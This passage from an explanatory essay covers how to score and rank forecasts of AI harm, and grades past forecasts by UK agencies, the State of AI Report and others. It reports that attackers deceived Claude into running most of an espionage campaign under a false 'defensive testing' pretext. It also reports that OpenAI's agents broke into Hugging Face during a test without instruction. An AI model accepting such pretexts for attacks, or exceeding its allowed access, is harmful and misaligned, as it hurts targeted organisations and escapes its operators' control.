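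A forecast that names a source can still be graded in a way that contradicts what happened. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a betting market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to give any, so the market's operators settled the bet as "no". Gil calls such a question *misaligned*, because its exact wording doesn't match what people wanted to know. The scam forecast has a milder version of this problem, because complaints that mention AI could rise just because victims learn to mention it on the form. A second entry based on a survey of victims would help.

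Sources also disappear, as OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion did before it could settle a question in the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) say Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They lost one of their own questions when a US government shutdown stopped the data it depended on. A compiler can prepare for this by adding a condition such as "void if the FBI has not published by the end of 2028 or has changed how it counts AI crimes".

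Well-worded forecasts don't take long to grade. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question on average, so grading a list of ten would take about two hours.

### Putting a number on "unlikely"

Some compilers dislike printing "55%" because it looks more exact than their evidence. British intelligence analysts share this worry and use words with fixed meanings instead. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current scale, called the probability yardstick.

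| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates 22% has to round up or down. Someone grading the forecasts can use the middle of each range, which makes "unlikely" 30% and "highly likely" 85%. Events that an analyst calls unlikely should therefore happen about three times in ten, and a reader who takes the word to mean "won't happen" will unfairly blame the analyst when one happens.

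The analysts separately rate their confidence in the evidence as high, moderate or low. A 30% chance based on ten years of fraud records and a 30% chance based on a hunch are the same forecast, but the second is more likely to change next month.

"Could", "may" and "might" are not on the yardstick. They fit any probability above zero, so no outcome can count against a forecast that uses them. The guidance tells analysts to avoid sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen". The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* prints the yardstick at the end but still warns that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content".

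"Can" also misleads because people evidently take it to mean the top of a range. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes experiments in which people learned that a set of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They answered 1.5 hours when asked how long a battery *will* last and 3.5 when asked how long one *can* last. The estimate of American losses to cloned-voice calls in 2027 ran from $50 million to $4.6 billion, with a median of $480 million. The headline "Voice cloning can cost Americans $4.6 billion next year" would be defensible, but it would give readers a figure almost ten times the median.

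Ordinary probability words are also less clear than their users think. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people in which most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. A review of 20 studies, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found that people broadly agree on the meaning of most of 52 such expressions, but not on that of "possible". *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found that weather forecasters' judgements of likelihood shifted with how severe the event was, which may also be a problem for danger lists. The safest course is to print the word and the number together, such as "unlikely (30%)".

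Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, tried to get American intelligence analysts to tie probability words to numbers and failed. Fifty years later, their agencies had still not systematically checked how accurate their estimates were, according to *Assessing estimative accuracy* (2014).

### Scoring the probabilities

The *Brier score* measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. For each forecast, subtract the outcome from the probability, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of the squares, so lower is better. Here are one "highly likely" and two "unlikely" forecasts:

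| Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Happened (1) | 0.0225 |
| 0.30 | Did not happen (0) | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | Happened (1) | 0.49 |

The average is 0.6025 ÷ 3, or about 0.20. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Most of the 0.20 comes from the last row, because squaring gives large errors much more weight.

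Squaring the errors also means that compilers get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A compiler who believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% worsens it to 0.25.

Beating 0.25 is easy when most of the events are rare, so forecasters are better compared with someone who knew only how often such events happen. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) gave AI researchers a score of 0.19 for their forecasts of 32 technical milestones, and judged that ten of the milestones (31%) had been reached. Anyone who had said 31% for every milestone would have scored 0.21. The researchers did only slightly better, but nobody could have known the 31% in advance, and Levermore rounded the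 researchers' probabilities down, which worsened their score.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, which limits its use for danger lists. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 1.00, even though the first thought it a hundred times as likely.

Ten entries are also far too few to show reliably which of two forecasters is better. Suppose ten events each have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% for all of them while another says 60%. The worse forecaster will still get the better score about 35% of the time. It would take roughly 340 such questions, or about 34 years of yearly lists, for the expected gap between their scores to be twice its standard error. Compilers can reach that number sooner by attaching several narrow forecasts to each entry, provided that these don't all depend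 on the same event.

### Scoring the order

A ranking also claims that one hazard will do more harm than another, and *Spearman's rank correlation* tests that. Take each entry's predicted rank and its actual rank, square the difference, and add up the squares. With *n* entries, the score is

1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Suppose a compiler ranks five entries 1-2-3-4-5 and their actual order turns out to be 2-1-3-5-4. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so their squares sum to 4 and the score is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ 120 = 0.8. A perfect order scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1. Even a random order has a one-in-15 chance of scoring 0.8 or higher, because eight of the 120 possible orders do.

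The formula treats every place in the ranking as equally important. A list that put the most harmful hazard first and the other four in reverse order would score 0, the same as a list that put the least harmful hazard first and the other four in the correct order. The first list would be much more useful to readers who acted on it, so it helps to report separately whether the top entry was among the most harmful.

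Spearman's score also requires an actual order to compare the forecast with, and this is usually the harder part. Before the year starts, the compiler has to write down a common unit of harm and how to measure each entry in it. The score can't include entries whose harm is unknown.

### How the State of AI Report graded itself

The State of AI Report has the longest public record of this kind. Each edition since 2018 has ended with forecasts for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. A partial is a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. Of the ten forecasts from 2025, 2 were hits, 5 partials and 3 misses.

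The breakdown by subject covers forecasts from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out two subjects with one forecast each.

| Subject | Forecasts | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Biology | 3 | 67% |
| Safety | 3 | 67% |
| Media | 3 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The editors conclude that they predict technologists better than dealmakers and governments, but there are too few forecasts to establish that. If one geopolitics miss had been a hit, the geopolitics score would have been 63%, the same as for research, and policy already scores higher than research. The 67% for safety doesn't show any skill at predicting harm either, because its three forecasts were about a research institution becoming secretive, a company changing its governance, and investment in AI alignment.

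A compiler who is confident that a harm is coming should be much less confident that it will arrive by the end of the year. In 2018 the editors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American-Chinese trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The editors were also too early in forecasting, in 2023, that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model.

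Many of the recent partial grades come from the wording. Four of the five forecasts graded partial from 2025 combined two conditions. One required President Trump to ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court to strike the order down. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* notes that Trump signed an order challenging such laws two months after the forecast was published. The Supreme Court hadn't ruled on it. Another forecast required opposition to data centres to spread across the country and to sway the 2026 elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the editors graded it partial because they were publishing before the November vote. Splitting each forecast in two and grading only after the deadline would have removed most of the doubt.

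People who grade their own forecasts can be generous. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, published before the 2026 edition, explained that a scheduled United Nations debate on AI would not satisfy a forecast of an emergency debate set off by an attack. The editors later graded that forecast as partially correct because AI risks had reached the Security Council, although the Council had already debated AI in September 2025, before they made the forecast. The scorecard also counts as a hit an older forecast that an AI-generated song would reach the American top ten or Spotify's list of the year's top hits, partly because one reached number 27 in Germany. The editors promise never to change a forecast's wording, but the scorecard discloses that they broadened one about AI chips and then graded it as a hit.

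Outsiders have made the opposite complaint, that the editors grade themselves too strictly. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* calls the previous year's score of five out of ten "tough but fair" and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the editors could have claimed seven or eight. The editors publish a reason for every verdict, so anyone can find the doubtful ones.

The same review collected probabilities for the 2025 forecasts from a language model, GPT-5 Pro. Whether the model did better or worse than assigning 50% to every forecast depends on how the grader counts the five partials. Its Brier score is 0.16 if all five count as not having happened, and 0.29, the worse result, if they all count as having happened.

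Nathan Benaich, who writes the State of AI Report, also runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The firm has an interest in AI doing well and in having a good forecasting record to advertise, although Benaich, in *Full Reference for LLMs*, calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. This interest probably affects which forecasts the report includes more than how Benaich grades them, and it has almost no forecasts of people getting hurt.

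The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI, also grades his own forecasts. *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* reports that, by his own count, he got 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 right. This doesn't make him twice as good a forecaster as Benaich, because anyone can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions, and the State of AI Report's editors say they deliberately choose unlikely events. If both had published probabilities, readers could have allowed for the difference in difficulty. A compiler who wants readers to trust the grades should also ask someone else to do the grading, preferably someone who disagreed with the list.

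### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose the compiler of a list warns that a hospital note-taking tool has a dangerous default setting, hospitals change the setting, and no patient comes to harm. A grader who looks only at the outcome will mark the entry as a miss. The compiler will want to call it a success, but someone who had warned about an imaginary fault would want to do the same.

The compiler can prepare for this by writing two conditional forecasts: a 40% chance of a serious injury if most hospitals leave the setting alone, and a 5% chance if most change it. The grader scores only the forecast whose condition came true. If there is a 60% chance that most hospitals will change the setting, the overall probability of a serious injury is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19. The entry should give 19% as its forecast and 40% as the reason for the warning. If the compiler printed only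 the 40%, they would look overconfident year after year because people acted on the warnings.

Comparing hospitals that acted with those that didn't gives some evidence of whether the danger was real. Suppose 120 hospitals changed the setting and had one injury in total, while 80 didn't and had eight. At the second group's rate, the first group would have had twelve injuries, so the change seems to have prevented about eleven. The true number may be lower, since hospitals that respond to warnings are probably more careful in other ways. Some may also have changed the setting because the manufacturer told them to. A compiler should claim credit only for a remedy that the entry named in advance and that there is evidence people adopted.

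Metaculus tries to avoid questions whose forecasts could cause harm by bringing about or preventing the event. A danger list can't follow that rule, because people often publish one to prevent the events it covers.

### False alarms and missed harms

Even a good list will contain false alarms. If each warning costs hospitals $100,000 in staff time and prevents $2 million of harm when the danger is real, a warning is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 5% likely to be real. A compiler who issues twenty warnings at 10% each should expect eighteen false alarms. The twenty warnings would cost $2 million, and the two correct ones would prevent $4 million of harm.

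That calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on readers. If half the hospitals stop paying attention after the eighteenth, the next warning will protect half as many patients, even if the danger is certain. Stating the 10% probability in each warning should help, because readers who knew the odds have less reason to feel misled.

The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. A 90% forecast for a harm that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and so does a 10% forecast for a harm that does, although the second may have left people unprotected. Because the score measures only accuracy, whoever compiles the forecasts has to weigh the consequences of each kind of error separately when deciding whom to warn.

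Harms missing from the list don't affect either score, and they are easy to overlook unless someone looks for them. The criteria used in that search can also fail. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten incidents and identified design patterns that lead to systematic under-detection. A search of news-based databases would also miss slow harms such as dependence on chatbots.

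A list can be graded on its omissions if it ends with an entry such as "A hazard not on this list will do more measurable harm in 2027 than our tenth entry. Probability: 40%." To grade that entry, the compiler has to search sources named in advance for harms the list missed. The entry also gives the compiler a reason to admit how much the list may have left out.

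## How earlier forecasts of AI harm turned out

Few past forecasts of AI harm came with a probability and a named source, but a grader can often split a forecast into separate claims and check each one. The grader can mark each claim as right, partly right, wrong, *open* (the deadline has not passed) or *unclear* (the deadline has passed, but nobody has measured what the claim predicted).

### The British government's forecast for 2025

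In October 2023 the UK government published an assessment of generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures, sound or video. The analysts looked ahead to 2025, left out military uses, and used words from the probability yardstick to show how likely many of their claims were. In the table below, a forecast that called an event "unlikely" counts as right if the event didn't happen.

| Claim about the period to 2025 | Stated likelihood | Grade |
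|---|---|---|
| Companies will release larger and better language models | Almost certain | Right |
| Technical progress will slow down | Unlikely | Right |
| Open models will overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely | Right |
| Generative AI will fully automate hacking | Unlikely | Right, narrowly |
| Risks that nobody anticipated will emerge | Almost certain | Right |
| Criminals will use AI to make eight kinds of crime more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | Partly right |
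| Digital risks will be the most likely and do the most damage | None given | Partly right |
| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | None given | Wrong, on present evidence |
| Physical risks will rise | Likely | Unclear |
| Unskilled attackers will manage attacks that used to be beyond them | Almost certain | Unclear |

The analysts did well on the first five claims. If each probability word is read as the midpoint of its range, their Brier score is 0.04, which is close to perfect. But most of these claims were easy to predict. If the stated probabilities were accurate and the claims independent, there was about a 40% chance that all five would turn out as the analysts expected. Only two of the five, on automated hacking and unforeseen risks, are about danger.

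Automated hacking came closest to causing the harm that was forecast. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the AI company detected and stopped. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a group sponsored by the Chinese state got Anthropic's chatbot Claude to take part by falsely telling it that the work was defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 targets that included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

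People still did at least a tenth of the work, so the forecast that AI was "unlikely to fully automate" it was correct, but only because of the word "fully". If Claude saved the group 80% to 90% of its labour, the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations. A security manager who took the forecast as a reason to relax would have been badly misled.

The deadline was also vague. The analysts mostly wrote "by 2025" or "to 2025", but once wrote "over the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. Anthropic reported the campaign seven months later, so it wouldn't count under the shorter deadline.

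The claim about digital risks is hard to grade. The analysts put cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images into one category, and a category that wide was almost certain to come first. The FBI's complaint figures and Gallup's survey of victims are good evidence that fraud with AI had become common by the end of the period. But nobody has a comparable figure for damage to politics or physical systems, so ranking digital risks as "highest impact" depends on judgement.

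The analysts also predicted that political risks would become as significant as digital ones over the same period. This is hard to reconcile with their other claim, because if political risks had caught up by 2025, digital risks would no longer have clearly been the highest. A grader could have marked one of the two claims as right whatever happened.

The forecast about criminals covered eight crimes: voice cloning, impersonation, fraud, scams, ransomware, currency theft, data harvesting, and sexual images of children. The evidence is strong for fraud, impersonation, and sexual images, and much weaker for ransomware and currency theft. A separate forecast for each crime would have shown which ones the analysts understood.

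The analysts correctly predicted that unanticipated risks would emerge, but the prediction was not much use because some surprises were almost certain. A reader could have acted on it only by keeping some money and staff in reserve. One harm the analysts missed was emotional dependence on chatbots. Their warning about "over-reliance" referred to fragile supply chains controlled by a few firms.

### Two forecasts of AI-assisted hacking

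In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. Its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks.

The agency seems to have regarded this as fulfilled within a year. In its annual review, NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. But that was the agency's view of its own forecast, and its incident counts support only part of it, so the forecast is best graded as partly right. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the NCSC classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant" in its 2025 review. A year earlier, the agency had classed 89 of 430 that way. Serious incidents more than doubled while the total stayed flat, but neither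 count shows how many of the attacks involved AI.

The NCSC did better at predicting who would benefit. It judged that sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely" to be restricted to attackers with money, expertise and good training data, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 fits both judgments, since it was state-sponsored and ran its campaign that year.

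The agency was wrong about how such a group would do it. It had written that training AI on good data would "remain crucial" for effective use in cyber operations to 2025, so a capable state would need, for example, a large private collection of malicious software. The Chinese group instead used a commercial chatbot and told it a false story. The mistake matters for forecasting because other groups can get a chatbot account much more easily than a private collection of malicious software.

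The NCSC also forecast how much AI would help at each stage of an attack. It expected AI to help most with researching targets and phishing, and to give little or no help with *lateral movement*, or moving from one computer to another inside a network. Claude carried out too much of the 2025 campaign to have been confined to research and phishing. The agency had told readers that it was assuming no major breakthrough in AI, and that they should keep this assumption under review.

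In May 2025 the NCSC published a second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Most of its claims cover a period that has not ended yet.

| Claim about the period to 2027 | Stated likelihood | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks will become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Right so far |
| Attackers will exploit more known flaws that owners haven't fixed | Almost certain | Right so far |
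| Criminals will get round safeguards and sell AI hacking tools as a service | Highly likely | Partly right so far |
| Somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely | Open |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable, if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | Open |
| Everyone will have access to AI for defence | Remote chance | Open |

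The evidence for the first three grades is very recent. In April 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, still described the number of nationally significant incidents as "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, designed for security testing, use AI agents to break into computers. Attackers now run them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

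An attack on the European Commission in October reportedly involved one of these programs, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC found that the programs work faster than a human attacker, search more exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This closely matches the second claim in the table. The third claim was only partly right. Resellers are selling illegal access, as predicted, but many attackers can use an open model instead.

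The same announcement weakens the government's 2023 claim about unskilled attackers. The NCSC described an "uplift in capability", but it also said the agents' tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get. If so, most of these attackers were carrying out familiar attacks faster, and examples of the 2023 assessment's "previously unattainable attacks" are still hard to find.

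A "marked rise" could mean 20% or 500%. Part of it may also be that attackers' use of AI has become easier to detect. The programs generate a lot of activity that defenders can easily spot, whereas a phishing email written by a chatbot looks like any other email. Attackers may have been using AI for years without investigators being able to tell until they switched to these programs.

The agency's statements in the same month also seem to conflict. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws with the help of AI, but that experts hadn't yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency announced a rise since September. Both can be true if attackers were mostly using old, unfixed flaws and had not yet started exploiting the new ones.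 In that case, the larger increase may still be to come.

Recent evidence makes fully automated attacks look more likely than the NCSC forecast when it called them "unlikely". The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the government's AI Security Institute. This doesn't settle the claim, because a test network isn't a real company with staff watching for intruders, but anyone making the forecast now would want a probability higher than about 30%.

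The NCSC has since published a forecast that runs to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). It now considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. It also expects them to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale by 2028, as RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports. Updating a forecast is sensible, but readers who look only at the newest one won't find out whether the old one was right, so a grader should keep the 2025 document and mark it at the end of 2027.

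### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In the months before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes would disrupt them. Respondents to a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, and the Forum pointed to the elections due in that period. The British analysts' claim about political risks reflected the same widespread concern.

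Forecasters correctly warned that fakes would appear. Early in 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Krietzberg recounts in *Progress & Predictions 2025* that later in the year Elon Musk shared AI-generated images and videos of Biden and Kamala Harris. Meta and OpenAI reported shutting down covert influence campaigns that had tried to use their AI products.

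Researchers counted fewer AI fakes in elections than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election campaign and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. Half involved no attempt to deceive voters. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the people behind the deceptive cases could have made similar material cheaply without AI.

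Meta reached the same conclusion about its own services, saying that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way" and that any impact was "modest and limited in scope". Meta has an obvious interest in reporting little harm. It also reported refusing nearly 600,000 requests to generate images of the American candidates. Nobody knows how many of those requests came from people who meant to deceive, but the warnings may have prevented some fakes by leading companies to block such requests.

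In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, after the authorities released intelligence about a covert campaign on social media. Deepfakes had little to do with this, the most dramatic disruption of the year, so a forecast of election interference would have been right only if it hadn't specified deepfakes.

People who still think the warnings were justified have a point when they reply that nobody could have detected the effect. Suppose a fake moves 0.2% of voters from one candidate to the other. Detecting that shift by polling before and after would take about 500,000 respondents per poll. Yet it could reverse a result with a margin under 0.4 points.

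However, this argument supports only a modest version of the warning. An effect too small for any poll to detect can't have changed the result of an election that a candidate won by five points. The argument also applies equally to leaflets, rumours and television advertisements, so it gives no reason to rank deepfakes above them.

A stronger reply is that fakes do damage that vote counts don't measure. As people learn how convincing fakes can be, it becomes easier to dismiss real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-generated. If voters gradually stop believing true recordings, the harm may be serious, but it won't be visible in any single election result. Researchers would have to ask people the same questions about trust every year, and even then AI would be one of many possible causes of any decline.

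Later elections haven't clearly changed that assessment. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video of a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This was the kind of last-minute deception that people had feared, but Connolly won with about 63% of the vote. Because her margin was so large, the result doesn't show what the same video would do in a close election. The American midterms of November 2026 were a month ago, so it is too soon to assess them.

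The claim that deepfakes would visibly disrupt the 2024 elections was wrong, and it is unclear whether the claim that they would erode trust was right. Most of the warnings didn't distinguish between these two harms.

### The UCL crime ranking, halfway through

In February 2019, the delegates at University College London ranked AI crimes for the following 15 years, so their forecast runs until 2034. They did not predict how often each crime would happen, and there is no common measure of harm for ranking the crimes today. But nearly eight years is long enough to see which rankings look sensible.

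"AI-enabled future crime" ranked audio and video impersonation first, and such impersonation has become an ordinary part of fraud. The paper described callers posing as relatives to get money from elderly parents, which criminals now do. Its "high" rating for tailored phishing also looks right. By January 2024, the NCSC reported that generative AI could already write convincing lures without the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to reveal phishing.

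AI-written fake news, also rated high, now looks overrated for the same reasons as election deepfakes. The delegates gave it an above-average score for harm because it could influence votes, "whether or not this has already been done". Evidence from 2024 suggests that producing false stories was not the main obstacle to influencing votes.

There seems to have been no attack so far that used a driverless vehicle as a weapon. In Magdeburg in December 2024 and New Orleans in January 2025, the attackers drove into crowds themselves. The delegates thought a driverless attack would appeal to terrorists because it removes the need to recruit drivers, but attackers who are willing to die or be arrested can do the driving. The forecast should stay open because driverless taxis are spreading and about seven years remain. Even so, the crime wouldn't have belonged near the top of a one-year list in any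 year up to now.

The delegates most clearly misplaced learning-based cyberattacks, which they ranked in the middle. They meant attacks that are both tailored and massive, in which software probes many systems at once and learns where each is weak. This closely matches what the NCSC reported in November 2026. The delegates thought these attacks would be harmful and profitable but were less certain that anyone could carry them out. Under the workshop's minimum rule, those doubts kept the crime's ranking down. The 2019 ranking was therefore most likely to be wrong about crimes that technology was about to make easy, and a ranking covering 15 years should allow for many such changes.

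### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete a test, though nobody had told them to attack the company. The event is useful for checking earlier lists of AI dangers because a familiar kind of damage had an unfamiliar cause.

| List | Nearest entry | Did it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, 2019 | Learning-based cyberattacks | The method, but not the cause |
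| UK government, 2023 | Unanticipated risks from unpredictable AI systems | Only in the vaguest terms |
| NCSC, 2024 and 2025 | AI-assisted attacks by states and criminals | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cyberattacks | The capability, but OpenAI misjudged how close it was |
| MIT's survey, late 2025 | Dangerous capabilities | Yes, as part of a very broad entry |

The compilers whose lists came closest had started from what AI systems might do. The entry on dangerous capabilities in MIT's list doesn't depend on who or what causes the harm, so it would cover the break-in whatever the explanation. But the entry is broad enough to include biological weapons too, and it wouldn't have led anyone at Hugging Face to check for intruders from another company's test.

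Forecasts that started from criminals and hostile states missed the Hugging Face break-in, which had no human attacker. Each of UCL's crimes needs a criminal, and the NCSC considered only hostile attackers. The NCSC wrote that fully automated "advanced" attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027, and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". Whether the break-in proves this forecast wrong depends on whether an "attack" requires somebody who intends it, and on how "advanced" it has to be. The NCSC was plainly thinking of human attackers with AI tools, so *open* remains the fairest grade, but anyone who used the forecast to judge how soon software might break into a company by itself would have been misled.

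The same assumption appears in forecasts specifically about agents. In January 2025 the AI ethicist Nell Watson told Krietzberg that agentic systems would "certainly be employed to target systems and individuals". Watson was right that agents would attack systems, but "employed" implies that somebody would be directing them.

OpenAI's agents may not be an isolated case. *Cyber roundup*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, discusses an AI Security Institute report on an incident in which one failing was a lack of restrictions on agents' access to the open internet. The institute identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage. Two incidents can't establish a rate, but they justify a separate entry for accidents during testing. These accidents need different remedies from harm caused by criminals, because the people who can prevent them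 are the developers running the tests.

### Direction, timing and victims

The forecasters were mostly right about direction. They expected more fraud, more convincing fakes and more AI-assisted hacking, and all of these happened. They deserve only modest credit for this, because an increase is nearly always a safe prediction when a technology is improving and spreading. A forecaster who predicted an increase in every crime on a list would score well without being able to rank any of them. Estimates of how large the increases would be would have been more useful, but none of the forecasters gave any.

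The forecasts were less reliable on timing, with some expecting harm too early and others too late. The election warnings were too early, and the harm they predicted may never come. The NCSC's "marked rise" began about eight months after its first two-year forecast ended, though a less noticeable rise may have started sooner. But largely automated hacking arrived close to the date by which the government had thought full automation unlikely, and UCL's delegates underrated automated attacks that became common within eight years.

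Respondents to the 2025 survey of AI forecasts underestimated hacking ability but overestimated software repair, which only partly fits the idea that forecasters expect social effects too soon and technical abilities too late. A handful of cases chosen for their interest can support wider forecast ranges, but not a general correction such as adding a year to every political forecast. A compiler who is 90% sure that a harm will arrive within four years, but has no idea which year, should give it about a 22% chance of arriving in the coming year.

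The forecasters did worst at identifying victims. The British analysts wrote mainly about institutions, infrastructure, elections and public trust, and UCL's delegates gave low harm scores to crimes against one person at a time. Yet many of the best-documented victims since then have been individuals, such as people tricked by a cloned voice, girls whose classmates made fake nudes of them, and teenagers who became dependent on a chatbot. The government did include child sexual abuse images in its assessment, but it expected criminals to make them, and many of those responsible turned out to be other children.

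Krietzberg, a technology journalist, did better on this in January 2025. His biggest concerns for the year included deepfake abuse, especially in schools, and artificial companionship, which he expected to increase isolation and addiction. He had spent the previous year reporting on victims of both. Starting with people who are already being hurt seems to be a good way to predict who will be hurt the next year, although it is easy to pick out a successful forecaster in hindsight, and some of his other expectations were vaguer.

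The company executives he interviewed mostly predicted harm to businesses. Ajay Amlani, the president of iProov, expected a fake video of a Fortune 500 chief executive announcing a false merger to significantly disrupt financial markets in 2025. No such video seems to have done so. Amlani also predicted that the incident would speed up the adoption of identity checks, which iProov sells. The head of Pindrop, which works on detecting fake audio, expected deepfake attacks to "accelerate at an alarming rate". Both know a lot about fraud, and the second prediction was reasonable, but people who sell a defence will naturally think first of the victims who can pay for it, rather than of schoolgirls or lonely teenagers.

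Hugging Face was a different kind of unexpected victim, a company harmed by another company's experiment. Someone compiling the list can look for similar cases by asking whether each deliberate attack on it could also happen without an attacker. In 2026 the answer was yes for a cyberattack, but it is presumably no for a voice-clone scam, which requires someone who wants the money.

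## A ranking for 2027 worked through

Five hazards are enough to show how the steps fit together. The ranking covers people living in the United States from 1 January to 31 December 2027, and each entry specifies who suffers what:

- AI-run cyberattacks: people who lose money, or a service they need, after AI agents do most of the work of a break-in.
- Voice-cloned fraud: adults who lose money to a caller using a cloned voice.
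- Companion chatbots: under-18s who come to serious harm because of their conversations with a chatbot, such as injuring themselves or withdrawing from school and friends for months.
- Sexual images: teenagers of whom somebody makes a realistic fake nude.
- Biological weapons: people killed or injured in an attack that the attackers couldn't have carried out without AI.

Because of what happened at Hugging Face, the first entry includes break-ins that nobody ordered. The fourth entry leaves out adults, so its total is too low.

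### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Four of these hazards already hurt people regularly. The fifth is biological attack, and there is no public record of one that succeeded because of AI, so an estimate has to start from tests of the models.

The models do very well on written tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, the best of which outperformed biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions. In one of the institute's studies, the odds that people without a scientific background would write a workable laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high with AI as with only the internet.

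Carrying out a plan is much harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

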